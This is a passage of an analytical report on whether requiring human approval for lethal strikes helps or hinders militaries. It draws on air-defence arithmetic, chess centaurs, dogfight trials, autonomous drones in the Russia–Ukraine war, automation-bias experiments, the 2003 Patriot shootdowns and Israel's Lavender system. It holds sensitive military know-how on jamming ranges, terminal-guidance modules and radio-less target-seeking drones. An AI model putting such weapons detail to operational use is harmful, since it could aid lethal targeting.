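Against 8 drones, human approval is clearly better. Against 40, it lets 17 through, compared with 8 in automatic mode. The two modes let the same number through at 28.5 drones (22.8 ÷ 0.8), so the battery should switch to automatic mode against 29 or more. An enemy who knows this will try to send at least that many.

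Better software lowers the crossing point. If the software destroys 90 percent of its targets, the crossing point falls to about 25 drones. It can't fall below 24 as long as the operators are more accurate, because they have time for every drone in an attack of up to that size. Once the software matches their 95 percent accuracy, approval has no advantage in an attack of any size. More operators raise the crossing point. Five could clear 40 targets, and automatic mode would then be better only against 48 or more drones.

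The risk of hitting the wrong target also raises the crossing. Suppose that friendly aircraft are nearby, and that automatic mode shoots one down for every 20 drones it engages, while the operators never make this mistake. If the commander thinks losing an aircraft is as bad as letting two drones through, each drone the software engages is worth 0.7 to him instead of 0.8 (0.8 − 2 ÷ 20), and the crossing rises to about 33. If he thinks it is as bad as letting six through, the crossing rises to about 46. If he thinks it is as bad as letting 16 through, automatic mode is worth nothing to him, however large the attack. Most governments would probably consider shooting down an airliner even worse than that.

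The battery could also have its operators approve attacks on 24 of the 40 drones and let the software take on the other 16. Together they would stop 35.6, more than either would alone. This is the kind of human-machine team Work wanted, and it stops more drones because 16 of the attacks need no human approval. Work had already made an exception for missile defence, so the example doesn't contradict his promise, but it suggests that he would need more exceptions if other kinds of combat came to involve as many targets.

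### The case for taking people out

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, think that most high-intensity combat will look like the attack by 40 drones. They compare the human approver to Lucy in the *I Love Lucy* episode where she has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They accept for the sake of argument that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, but they deny that the two must therefore do better together, because a person who makes good decisions slowly can hold up everything else.

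In the invented example, each drone is a separate problem, so an operator who runs out of time misses some. Hill and Gerras argue that delays are worse in a network where many sensors and weapons depend on one another. While one decision waits for approval, the targets move, and later decisions rest on older information. They also expect overloaded operators to take shortcuts, such as approving many recommendations at once or changing the system's settings without permission.

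In the last part of their series, Hill and Gerras (2024) call for the United States to develop "empowered military AI", which would make lethal decisions independently. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall added that people could still supervise the AI, so he was arguing for a human on the loop, not for full automation.

Hill and Gerras are persuasive about speed, but they report no exercise or battle that a force lost because it required human approval. They sensibly ask for rigorous tests in which AI has to beat the best human experts, but they also want planners to assume from the start that AI will surpass people at making decisions in war. They would give up that assumption only after what would probably be decades of work and hundreds of billions of dollars, so almost no result in the near future could count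 against it.

Some of their War College colleagues disagree. According to War Room (2026), the college's online journal, a group of faculty members concluded that AI is good at the "science of control", such as processing data and speeding up staff work, but can't master the art of command. They worry that machines will rush people into decisions that make sense in a battle but are disastrous for the war.

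### Does war still need people in large numbers?

*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, makes a different case for people, arguing from history that when evenly matched powers fight for survival, each escalates until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. It warns that machines are likely to make wars easier to start and harder to finish, not cheap and controllable as Western governments hope. It also warns that killing people will remain the aim because human suffering is what changes a government's mind.

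The article contrasts this prospect with the size of Western forces. The United States had 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, about as many as its army alone had in 1955. Since 2000 the British army has shrunk from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950. Russia seems to have made a similar mistake when it invaded Ukraine with about 150,000 troops, a quarter of the number the Soviet Union sent into Czechoslovakia, a much smaller country, in 1968.

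This argument is about headcount, and a huge army could still let its weapons fire without approval. But headcount affects human approval, because the force has to recruit and train the people who approve attacks. In the invented example, adding two operators to the battery strengthened the case for human approval far more than improving the software from 80 to 90 percent weakened it. A force that is short of people will have to choose sooner between letting targets through and letting machines decide.

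*Ghost in the Machine* also suggests that human approval does not necessarily make war more humane. Human judgement can make a force more ruthless as well as more restrained, depending on what the people in charge fear. Elected governments made careful decisions to firebomb Tokyo and to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

Winning engagements may also do little to win the war. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, notes that the United States did not win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq despite its highly advanced forces. Lindsay also argues that a government shows it is willing to suffer for its aims when it sends soldiers. If it sends robots, the enemy can't tell whether it has chosen the most effective weapon or is unwilling to lose anybody, and may decide to find out by killing civilians. He cites evidence that militants in Pakistan carried out more terrorist attacks on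 civilians after drone strikes. Those drones had human operators, so the problem comes from fighting at a distance, and having a human approve every strike does not remove it.

### Do human-computer teams still win at chess?

Work's favourite evidence for human-machine teams came from chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more. According to the Department of Defense transcript, he told the Reagan forum that two amateurs with three ordinary computers had beaten a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. Players call such a team a centaur, and the contest freestyle or centaur chess. Freedberg explains that the software advises and the human makes the final decision on each move.

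Work's account of the results varied. In April 2015, he cited the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* for the view that a person and a machine together always beat a machine alone (*Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*). By September, he said they won 70 percent of the time (Defense News, 2015).

Human-computer teams did beat chess engines for some years, but the human contribution was probably smaller than Work implied. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on Cowen's own blog, Marginal Revolution, explains that the human usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, rather than adding his own chess judgement. The post adds that engines have for years been too strong for this to make sense, and that another program now chooses between them where the choice is still worth making.

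In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly every game in recent world championships has been a draw. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that people still contribute by researching openings with the engine. The article recommends a database of correspondence games, so it may be biased, but the claim is plausible. Players do this research before the game, so it is more like writing a weapon's instructions than approving its shots.

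In the LessWrong discussion *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern Branwen drew a general rule from this history that any combination of human and machine has at most ten years before the human becomes a liability. Another commenter objected that chess is a poor guide to the rest of life because both players can see the whole board and have a limited number of moves. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should have thought of that before they used chess as such a guide, and his reply applies to Work as well.

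The objection is still correct. In chess the data are complete and the aim is given, so players never have to weigh a gain against civilian lives. The decline of centaurs, or human-computer teams, is good evidence that people eventually stop adding anything to a machine's predictions in a task like that. Both their earlier success and their decline are poor evidence about judgement. The freestyle tournaments that the computer scientist Kenneth Regan studied in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* also gave each side at least an hour per game, while a crew defending a ship has seconds.

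### People against machines in the air

Contests between pilots and software resemble combat more closely than chess does. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, for which eight teams had written software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The winning program, made by a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset.

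The rules suited the software. It received its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out with his eyes and sensors, and the aircraft had only guns. The software also won by shooting while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, which Air Force pilots avoid in training because they might collide.

DARPA and the Air Force then put such software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The software first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but did not have to take over during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the software over 21 flights. The flights show that software can dogfight safely in a real aircraft, but they do not show that it does so better than a pilot, because the Air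 Force has not published the score. Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and afterwards told the Associated Press that he would trust its software to decide whether to launch weapons.

In 2023, researchers in Zurich reported that their autonomous racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. It lost some of the others by hitting a gate or its opponent. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It had one forward-facing camera, did all its computing on board, and reached almost 96 kilometres an hour on a winding course. When the event returned in January 2026, a human pilot reportedly won a close final against the best autonomous drone. If so, people and machines are about equally good at drone racing, and the result of a single race depends a good deal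 on who crashes.

All these contests have a clear aim and let developers practise in simulation as often as they like. These are the conditions in which Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect machines to do well. Results are less encouraging in planning, where aims are harder to specify. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on recent experiments with an army headquarters staff at the War College, expresses doubt that language models will suit planning above the level of individual battles in the near term.

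No pilot in these contests had to tell a civilian from a soldier. The contests also pitted a person against a machine, whereas testing Work's claim requires comparing the same machine with and without a requirement for human approval. An air-defence exercise could do this by having two identical batteries face the same mixture of drones, decoys and friendly aircraft. One battery would need a person's approval for each shot and the other would not, and the organisers would increase the number of drones until the battery that needed approval fell behind. They would have to agree beforehand on how many missed drones count as much as one friendly aircraft shot down.

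## What has the war between Russia and Ukraine shown?

Ukraine's elected government and Russia's authoritarian one have both let software finish attacks when jamming cuts pilots off from their drones. Russia seems to have been the first to use more than a few drones that search for targets by themselves, and Ukraine has since used some too. People still choose most of the targets on both sides, so human approval can't explain why Ukraine has held out. The initiative of its soldiers and engineers is a better explanation, although foreign aid and the advantages of defending probably matter as much.

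The war is a better test of Work's claim than most. The two armies fight on one front, face similar jamming, and build drones from much the same commercial cameras and chips. But they are only one pair of states, and Ukraine is a borderline democracy. It is also short of soldiers, which gives it a reason to automate regardless of its form of government. If Russia had still automated much further, that would support Work. A Ukrainian lead would be less informative, because the shortage would explain it just as well as trust does.

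Most of what outsiders know about Russian drones comes from Ukrainians who examined the wreckage, and most performance figures come from the units that fly the drones or the companies that sell them. Each side also copies the other quickly, so a lead may last only months.

### How a drone attack works

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Most carry an explosive charge that detonates when they hit the target. An attack typically starts when a reconnaissance drone spots a target. The crew launches the FPV drone from several kilometres away, and the pilot flies it to the area, finds the target on the video and steers into it. Until impact, radio has to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and the video back to the pilot.

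A jammer breaks this link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The drone is most vulnerable near the target, where it is far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammer. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer with an equally powerful transmitter is 200 metres away, the drone receives the jammer's signal (10,000 ÷ 200)² = 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

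For CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of soldiers, officials and manufacturers. The study reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A Ukrainian drone that can lock onto its target from beyond that range can fly through the jamming without its pilot's control.

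Terminal guidance lets a drone fly itself toward a target the pilot has chosen. The manufacturer attaches a small computer and a camera to an ordinary drone. One such module, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot sees a truck he wants to hit, he flips a switch and a red square appears around it on his screen. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone. If jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, a system called VGI-9 can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and he takes over again.

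VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report from January 2026, describes an attack near the border village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had filmed signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, which crashed when jamming cut their links. A third pilot, Lipa, tried a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map, and Lipa locked on. The Bumblebee lost contact as it neared the ground but kept going and exploded against the outer wall. Nobody knows whether it hurt any Russians.

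Lipa made the human decision in this attack when he locked on to the target. At 70 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away flies for about 26 seconds before it hits. If a civilian walks into view during that time and the link has gone, the pilot can't call the drone off. Lipa was still in the loop by the definition used here, because he chose the target.

A weapon chooses its own target when the operator gives it only an area or a list of things it may attack. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones may carry such a list, which he called a target library. If a drone loses its link before the pilot has locked on to a target and then picks one from the library, the software has chosen the target.

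| Type of drone | Who chooses the individual target | What happens if jamming cuts the radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV | The pilot, who can change his mind until impact | It usually crashes or misses |
| FPV with a fibre-optic cable | The pilot, who can change his mind until impact | Nothing, because it doesn't use a radio link |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot, when he locks on | It continues to the chosen target |
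| Drone that searches an area | The software | It goes on searching and attacks what it finds |

### How much does terminal guidance help?

Bondar's interviewees said that guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a crew needs one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates by users and sellers. People in several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but no published count of missions supports them. Crews may also save guided drones for large vehicles in plain view, which would make guidance seem more effective than it is.

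Part of the gain from guidance comes from replacing pilot skill. According to CSIS, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so it would only roughly double their success rate. Guidance helps novices much more, and soldiers can learn to use it in less than a day.

Others in Ukraine were less impressed. In May 2025 a manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). He said that small drones had trouble following moving targets and that their cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away.

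A test in September 2026 suggests that the technology has improved. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that seven companies' drones had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. At least for a single vehicle on a test range, that result fits a hit rate of 75 percent better than one of 50 percent, since a drone would have about an 84 percent chance of passing at the higher rate and a 50 percent chance at the lower.

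Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also says successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since January, but gives no starting number, which was probably low. Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. By June of that year neither side was using such drones on a large scale, and they still appear to be a small percentage of the total.

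The most precise Ukrainian statistic covers drones of every kind. The defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them against soldiers, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Requiring video makes hits harder to invent, but units have an incentive to claim as many as they can because the ministry rewards them for hits. The count also leaves out misses, so it can't be used to measure how much guidance helps.

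There is no comparable hit rate for Russian drones, only scattered observations. Russia began using the Lancet-3, an attack drone that can lock onto a target, in the second half of 2023. In footage published in January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a lighter guided drone for which an operator still chooses the target.

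### Drones that search for their own targets

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone, probably the V2U, as choosing its own targets. The V2U reportedly navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. Russia was said to be launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six, with their wings painted different colours so that the drones could recognise each other.

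Later versions provide better evidence, because a drone with no radio can't receive an operator's approval. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that Ukrainians who took apart V2Us from late 2025 found no hardware for outside communication. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that in July 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry described a similar version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, with a camera and a flight computer but no antenna. Russia was apparently using it widely in the Zaporizhzhia region. Without a radio, the drone also evades detectors that pick up control signals. The missing antenna doesn't prove that the software chooses among targets, since a drone could also fly to a fixed point that somebody entered before launch.

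Software recovered from a drone can help show how automated it was. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) says the drone had no connection to its operator and chose its own targets. McAuliffe calls it only partly autonomous because people had picked the general area. By this report's definitions, it was fully automated if nobody was supervising it, because choosing an area does not amount to approving an attack on a petrol station.

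Russia is also adding seekers to some of its long-range Geran drones, but people choose the targets and the onboard computer directs only the last part of the flight. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation, traces the work of Russian firms and researchers on similar guidance for jet-powered drones and cruise missiles. Some of its evidence comes from patents, which show what engineers are working on but not what the army uses.

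Ukraine has also used a drone that can choose targets without contact with a pilot, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister from January to July 2026. He said it had attacked targets in Crimea but was not yet in mass production. Ukraine also uses Hornet drones against supply vehicles far behind the front. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area" over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets that they found (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

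This is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's assurance in September that a human still decides on each strike. An operator may watch the Hornets and confirm their targets over a link, or officials may count the launch as the decision, much as Work did when he imagined a weapon following an admiral's list of enemy ships. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

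Both sides are also automating air defence. A Ukrainian system announced in June 2026 automates 95 percent of the work of intercepting a long-range attack drone, but an operator selects the target and authorises the attack, according to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*. Another Ukrainian interceptor, the Octopus, is designed to work without approval for each shot.

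Russia therefore seems to be ahead in using drones that pick their own targets, which is what Work predicted. But jamming explains this at least as well as distrust, and Russia may have more trouble keeping its pilots connected. While he was minister, Fedorov persuaded Elon Musk to switch off the Starlink satellite terminals Russian forces were using, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026). The shutdown can't explain the V2U, which came earlier, but it gave Russia another reason to want drones that don't need a link.

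### Keeping the pilot with a cable

Both armies have found a simpler way to beat jamming, which is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The thin cable unwinds behind the drone as it flies and carries the video and the pilot's commands. Jammers can't cut this link, so the pilot can break off an attack up to the last moment. But the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

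Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, from mid-2024, while its software for locking onto targets was still unreliable. A year later Ukraine was hurrying to catch up. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Russia led the way with drones guided by cable, which keep a pilot in control until impact, so it probably was not determined to take its soldiers out of the decision. It has used cables where they work and autonomous drones where it needs more range or no radio signal. Ukraine appears to choose in the same way. A cable doesn't protect the pilot, who has to stay within reach of the front.

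### Ukraine's shortage of people

According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, the elite Russian drone unit Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian drone crews behind the front since 2024. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Wounded soldiers wait between 24 and 72 hours for evacuation, so they may lose limbs to injuries that doctors could easily have treated earlier.

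The article also says that 200,000 soldiers are absent without leave and that two million men are evading mobilisation. Fedorov disclosed these figures when he took office, on 14 January 2026 according to TVN24's *Zmiany w rządzie Ukrainy. Wołodymyr Zełenski wskazał nowego ministra obrony*. They are therefore official, although a new minister has some reason to stress how bad things were before he arrived. The article's other figures are harder to check. It says that frontline units have 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should, and some only 30 percent, but Ukraine doesn't publish the strength of its units. The article doesn't name the brigade that had the terrible week, and that brigade's losses may not be typical.

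Fedorov said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". His near-term aim was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would keep a human in the loop. His ultimate aim was full autonomy, which might not. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that they had to replace soldiers with machines because Russia has so many more people.

So far Ukraine has mostly used drones and ground robots to move people farther from the fighting while keeping them in control. In December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely. In late 2025 armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days, again under remote control, and soldiers reloaded them every 48 hours.

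Ukraine's elected government wants machines partly because many of its people have left their units or refuse to join the army. It fears running out of soldiers, whereas the ruler in Work's argument fears that his soldiers will disobey him. Both have a reason to automate, so a democracy under enough pressure could plausibly end up with the same weapons.

### Initiative and central control

Ukraine's drone industry grew largely from volunteer workshops and small private companies. Engineers use free software and train small AI models on footage from the front, then sell modules that fit many kinds of drone. Military units can take complaints and requests directly to manufacturers.

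The government has built this freedom into its purchasing. Units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on drones, jammers and other equipment in an online shop run by Brave1, the state's defence technology programme. The ministry sets the number of points for each target, and units choose how to hit it and what to buy. This resembles mission command, although it may tempt units to chase points when a neighbouring unit needs their help. Soldiers similarly decide whether to use guidance software on a particular mission, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

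Decentralisation has also caused problems. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces complained that Ukrainian jammers often interfered with Ukrainian drones. The Institute for the Study of War found fragmented development, competition for resources and poor cooperation between the government and the military. The army is also less open to new ideas than its workshops suggest. Fedorov accused the army chief, General Oleksandr Syrsky, of blocking modernisation, and after a long dispute between the two, President Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July 2026.

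Russia also had volunteer groups, which did much of its early work on drones. In late 2023 the defence ministry set up a drone production centre at one volunteer battalion's base in occupied Donetsk, but the centre reportedly produced cheap drones vulnerable to Ukrainian jamming. The Kremlin has since tried to control the volunteers by keeping some away from the front and restricting how they raise money. The Institute for the Study of War thought this centralisation might hold back Russian work on AI drones.

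The best evidence for central control is Rubicon, a unit that the Russian defence ministry can supply with well-trained crews and good equipment and send where it matters most. The Cipher Brief reports that in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine invaded in 2024, Rubicon's attacks became so severe that Ukrainian forces withdrew. A central unit may be better than local workshops at spreading a method that works, even if the workshops are better at inventing one.

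### Why has Ukraine held out?

Human approval of each strike can't account for much of the difference between the Ukrainian and Russian armies' performance, because Russian pilots also choose most of their targets themselves. Approval may still help both armies, but the available hit rates don't measure its effect. They compare drones with and without terminal guidance, and a person chose the target in both cases.

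The evidence for initiative is better. The developer of Ukraine's new interceptor system took it from prototype to combat in less than a year, and front-line units have repeatedly changed their equipment faster than an ordinary defence ministry would. But initiative isn't confined to the democratic side. Russia was early with drones that lock onto targets, first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and apparently first to field many drones that search for targets on their own.

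Foreign aid is a strong rival explanation. Ukraine's allies have given it money, air defences and intelligence, including some of the information it uses to plan long-range drone attacks. Hours before Fedorov's dismissal, Ukraine signed deals with the European Union to boost drone production. Yet Ukraine has faced shortages despite the aid. Eliot Cohen, who wrote the introduction to Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), notes that in 2022 the United States made only slightly more artillery shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day. Russia has also received help from Iran and North Korea. Aid probably kept Ukraine in the war, and initiative helped it use that aid well.

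Russia has more soldiers, which makes Ukraine's survival harder to explain, but the number of Ukrainian drones helps explain it. Ukraine went from a few hundred drones at the start of the war to making millions a year, and at that scale even unreliable drones can stop vehicles from moving near the front. Drones don't hold ground, as Mick Ryan and others have pointed out, so Ukraine still needs infantry and artillery.

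Terrain and the advantages of defending probably explain much of Ukraine's success. Much of the front runs through flat, open country where an attacker has to cross fields in view of drones, while a defender can stay under cover. Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023 gained little ground against Russian minefields and prepared positions, even though its soldiers had new Western equipment and were as free to improvise as before. If initiative were the main reason for its success, Ukraine should have done better when it attacked.

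## How much do the humans in the loop actually decide?

How much a person in the loop decides depends on their time, information and freedom to refuse. In the best-known failures, at least one of these seems to have been missing. People don't inevitably approve whatever they are shown, and some evidence suggests that training helps them resist bad advice. But a military can obey a rule requiring human approval without anyone properly checking the target, and that kind of approval gives a democracy no advantage in battle.

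### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that software has labelled a tank. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it has proved more reliable than one's own judgement.

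Distrust of automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Time pressure is the simplest cause of automation bias. Someone with ten seconds can read the machine's answer but not examine the evidence behind it. A heavy workload has the same effect, which is a risk for any force as short of people as Ukraine's. Even with plenty of time, a reviewer who sees only what the software shows him can't find a mistake in its data. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion essay from the Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that oversight may be illusory when people rely on the same inputs as the machine.

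Fear of blame can also push people to agree with the system. If an air-defence officer overrules a warning and a missile hits a barracks, he will have to explain why he ignored the warning. If he acts on a false warning, he can say he followed procedure. But psychologists have found that people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, which might make him hesitate to fire. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on what his superiors punish.

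Better software can make people check less. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people over-relied on automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a made-up example, software proposes 1,000 targets and is wrong about 100. Alert reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes, so the force hits 20 wrong targets. An improved version is wrong about 30, but the reviewers have stopped expecting mistakes and catch only 6, so the force hits 24 wrong targets.

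### Experiments with random advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, several of its allies, Russia and China. Participants had to use features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aeroplane hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

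People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice roughly 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often when they had done well during practice.

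Switching was sometimes the right choice, because about half the advice was correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to stick with their first answer. Few participants reached the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

People deferred to the machine more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told participants that they were controlling armed drones and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight pictures of places for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A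 robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the second experiment, the robot's disagreement reduced participants' performance to below chance, even though the robot had warned them that it could make mistakes.

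Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not model real military procedure. Participants couldn't look again, ask for more information or find out whether their earlier answers had been right. The experiment therefore measures what people do when they are unsure and have only the machine's opinion to go on. Participants still used some judgement. They were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change their minds if they had first seen civilians.

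Soldiers may do better. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the other group. Only about half of these trials contained wrong advice, so the rates when the AI was wrong were roughly twice as high. Kahn and colleagues put them at about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for age, sex, skill and background in AI.

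By the study's count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the study defines following advice as switching to it, and the number of trials suggests that it counted people who already agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice.

The result fits the idea that training helps but can't prove it, because the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 percent of their practice answers correct against 52 percent for the public, and they took the test three years later. The cadets were also students, and in all three studies the supposed AI was a script that gave random advice. The results may therefore not carry over to an experienced targeting officer working with a current model that is usually right and gives fluent reasons.

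### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Trained crews operated the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, after the system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so it didn't have the wider picture of the airspace, and it received no friendly identification signal from the Tornado. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats, not on spotting false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

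On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18, this time after the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When its commanders ordered the launchers made ready, the system fired.

In the first case the crew launched the missile, and in the second the system fired by itself once the launchers were ready. Whether the crew or the system fired made little difference, because in both cases people had accepted the system's identification of what was in the sky. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures in an organisation that tended to use the automatic settings.

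The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving operators more control. It noted that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so fewer than one warning in five would have been true. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt any single warning, but Patriot crews' training was better suited to a war in which most objects in the sky were enemy missiles.

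### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

The most serious allegations that human approval was a formality come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to armed groups. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and that the army let them rely on it after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

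If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. Outsiders don't know how many of them the army attacked.

The officers also said that commanders had accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, more careful review would have prevented only some of the deaths. An analyst who spent an hour confirming that a man was a militant and then applied that limit would still have approved a strike that killed the man's neighbours.

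The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the first reports that reviews lasted seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders would accept.

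That explanation shifts responsibility from the reviewers to the commanders, but it doesn't refute what the officers said about their own work, and both accounts could be true of different units or weeks. The army has not published the records that would settle this, such as how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected. Until it does, the 20 seconds and the 10 percent error rate rest on the testimony of a few anonymous officers.

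### What Maven did in the Iran campaign

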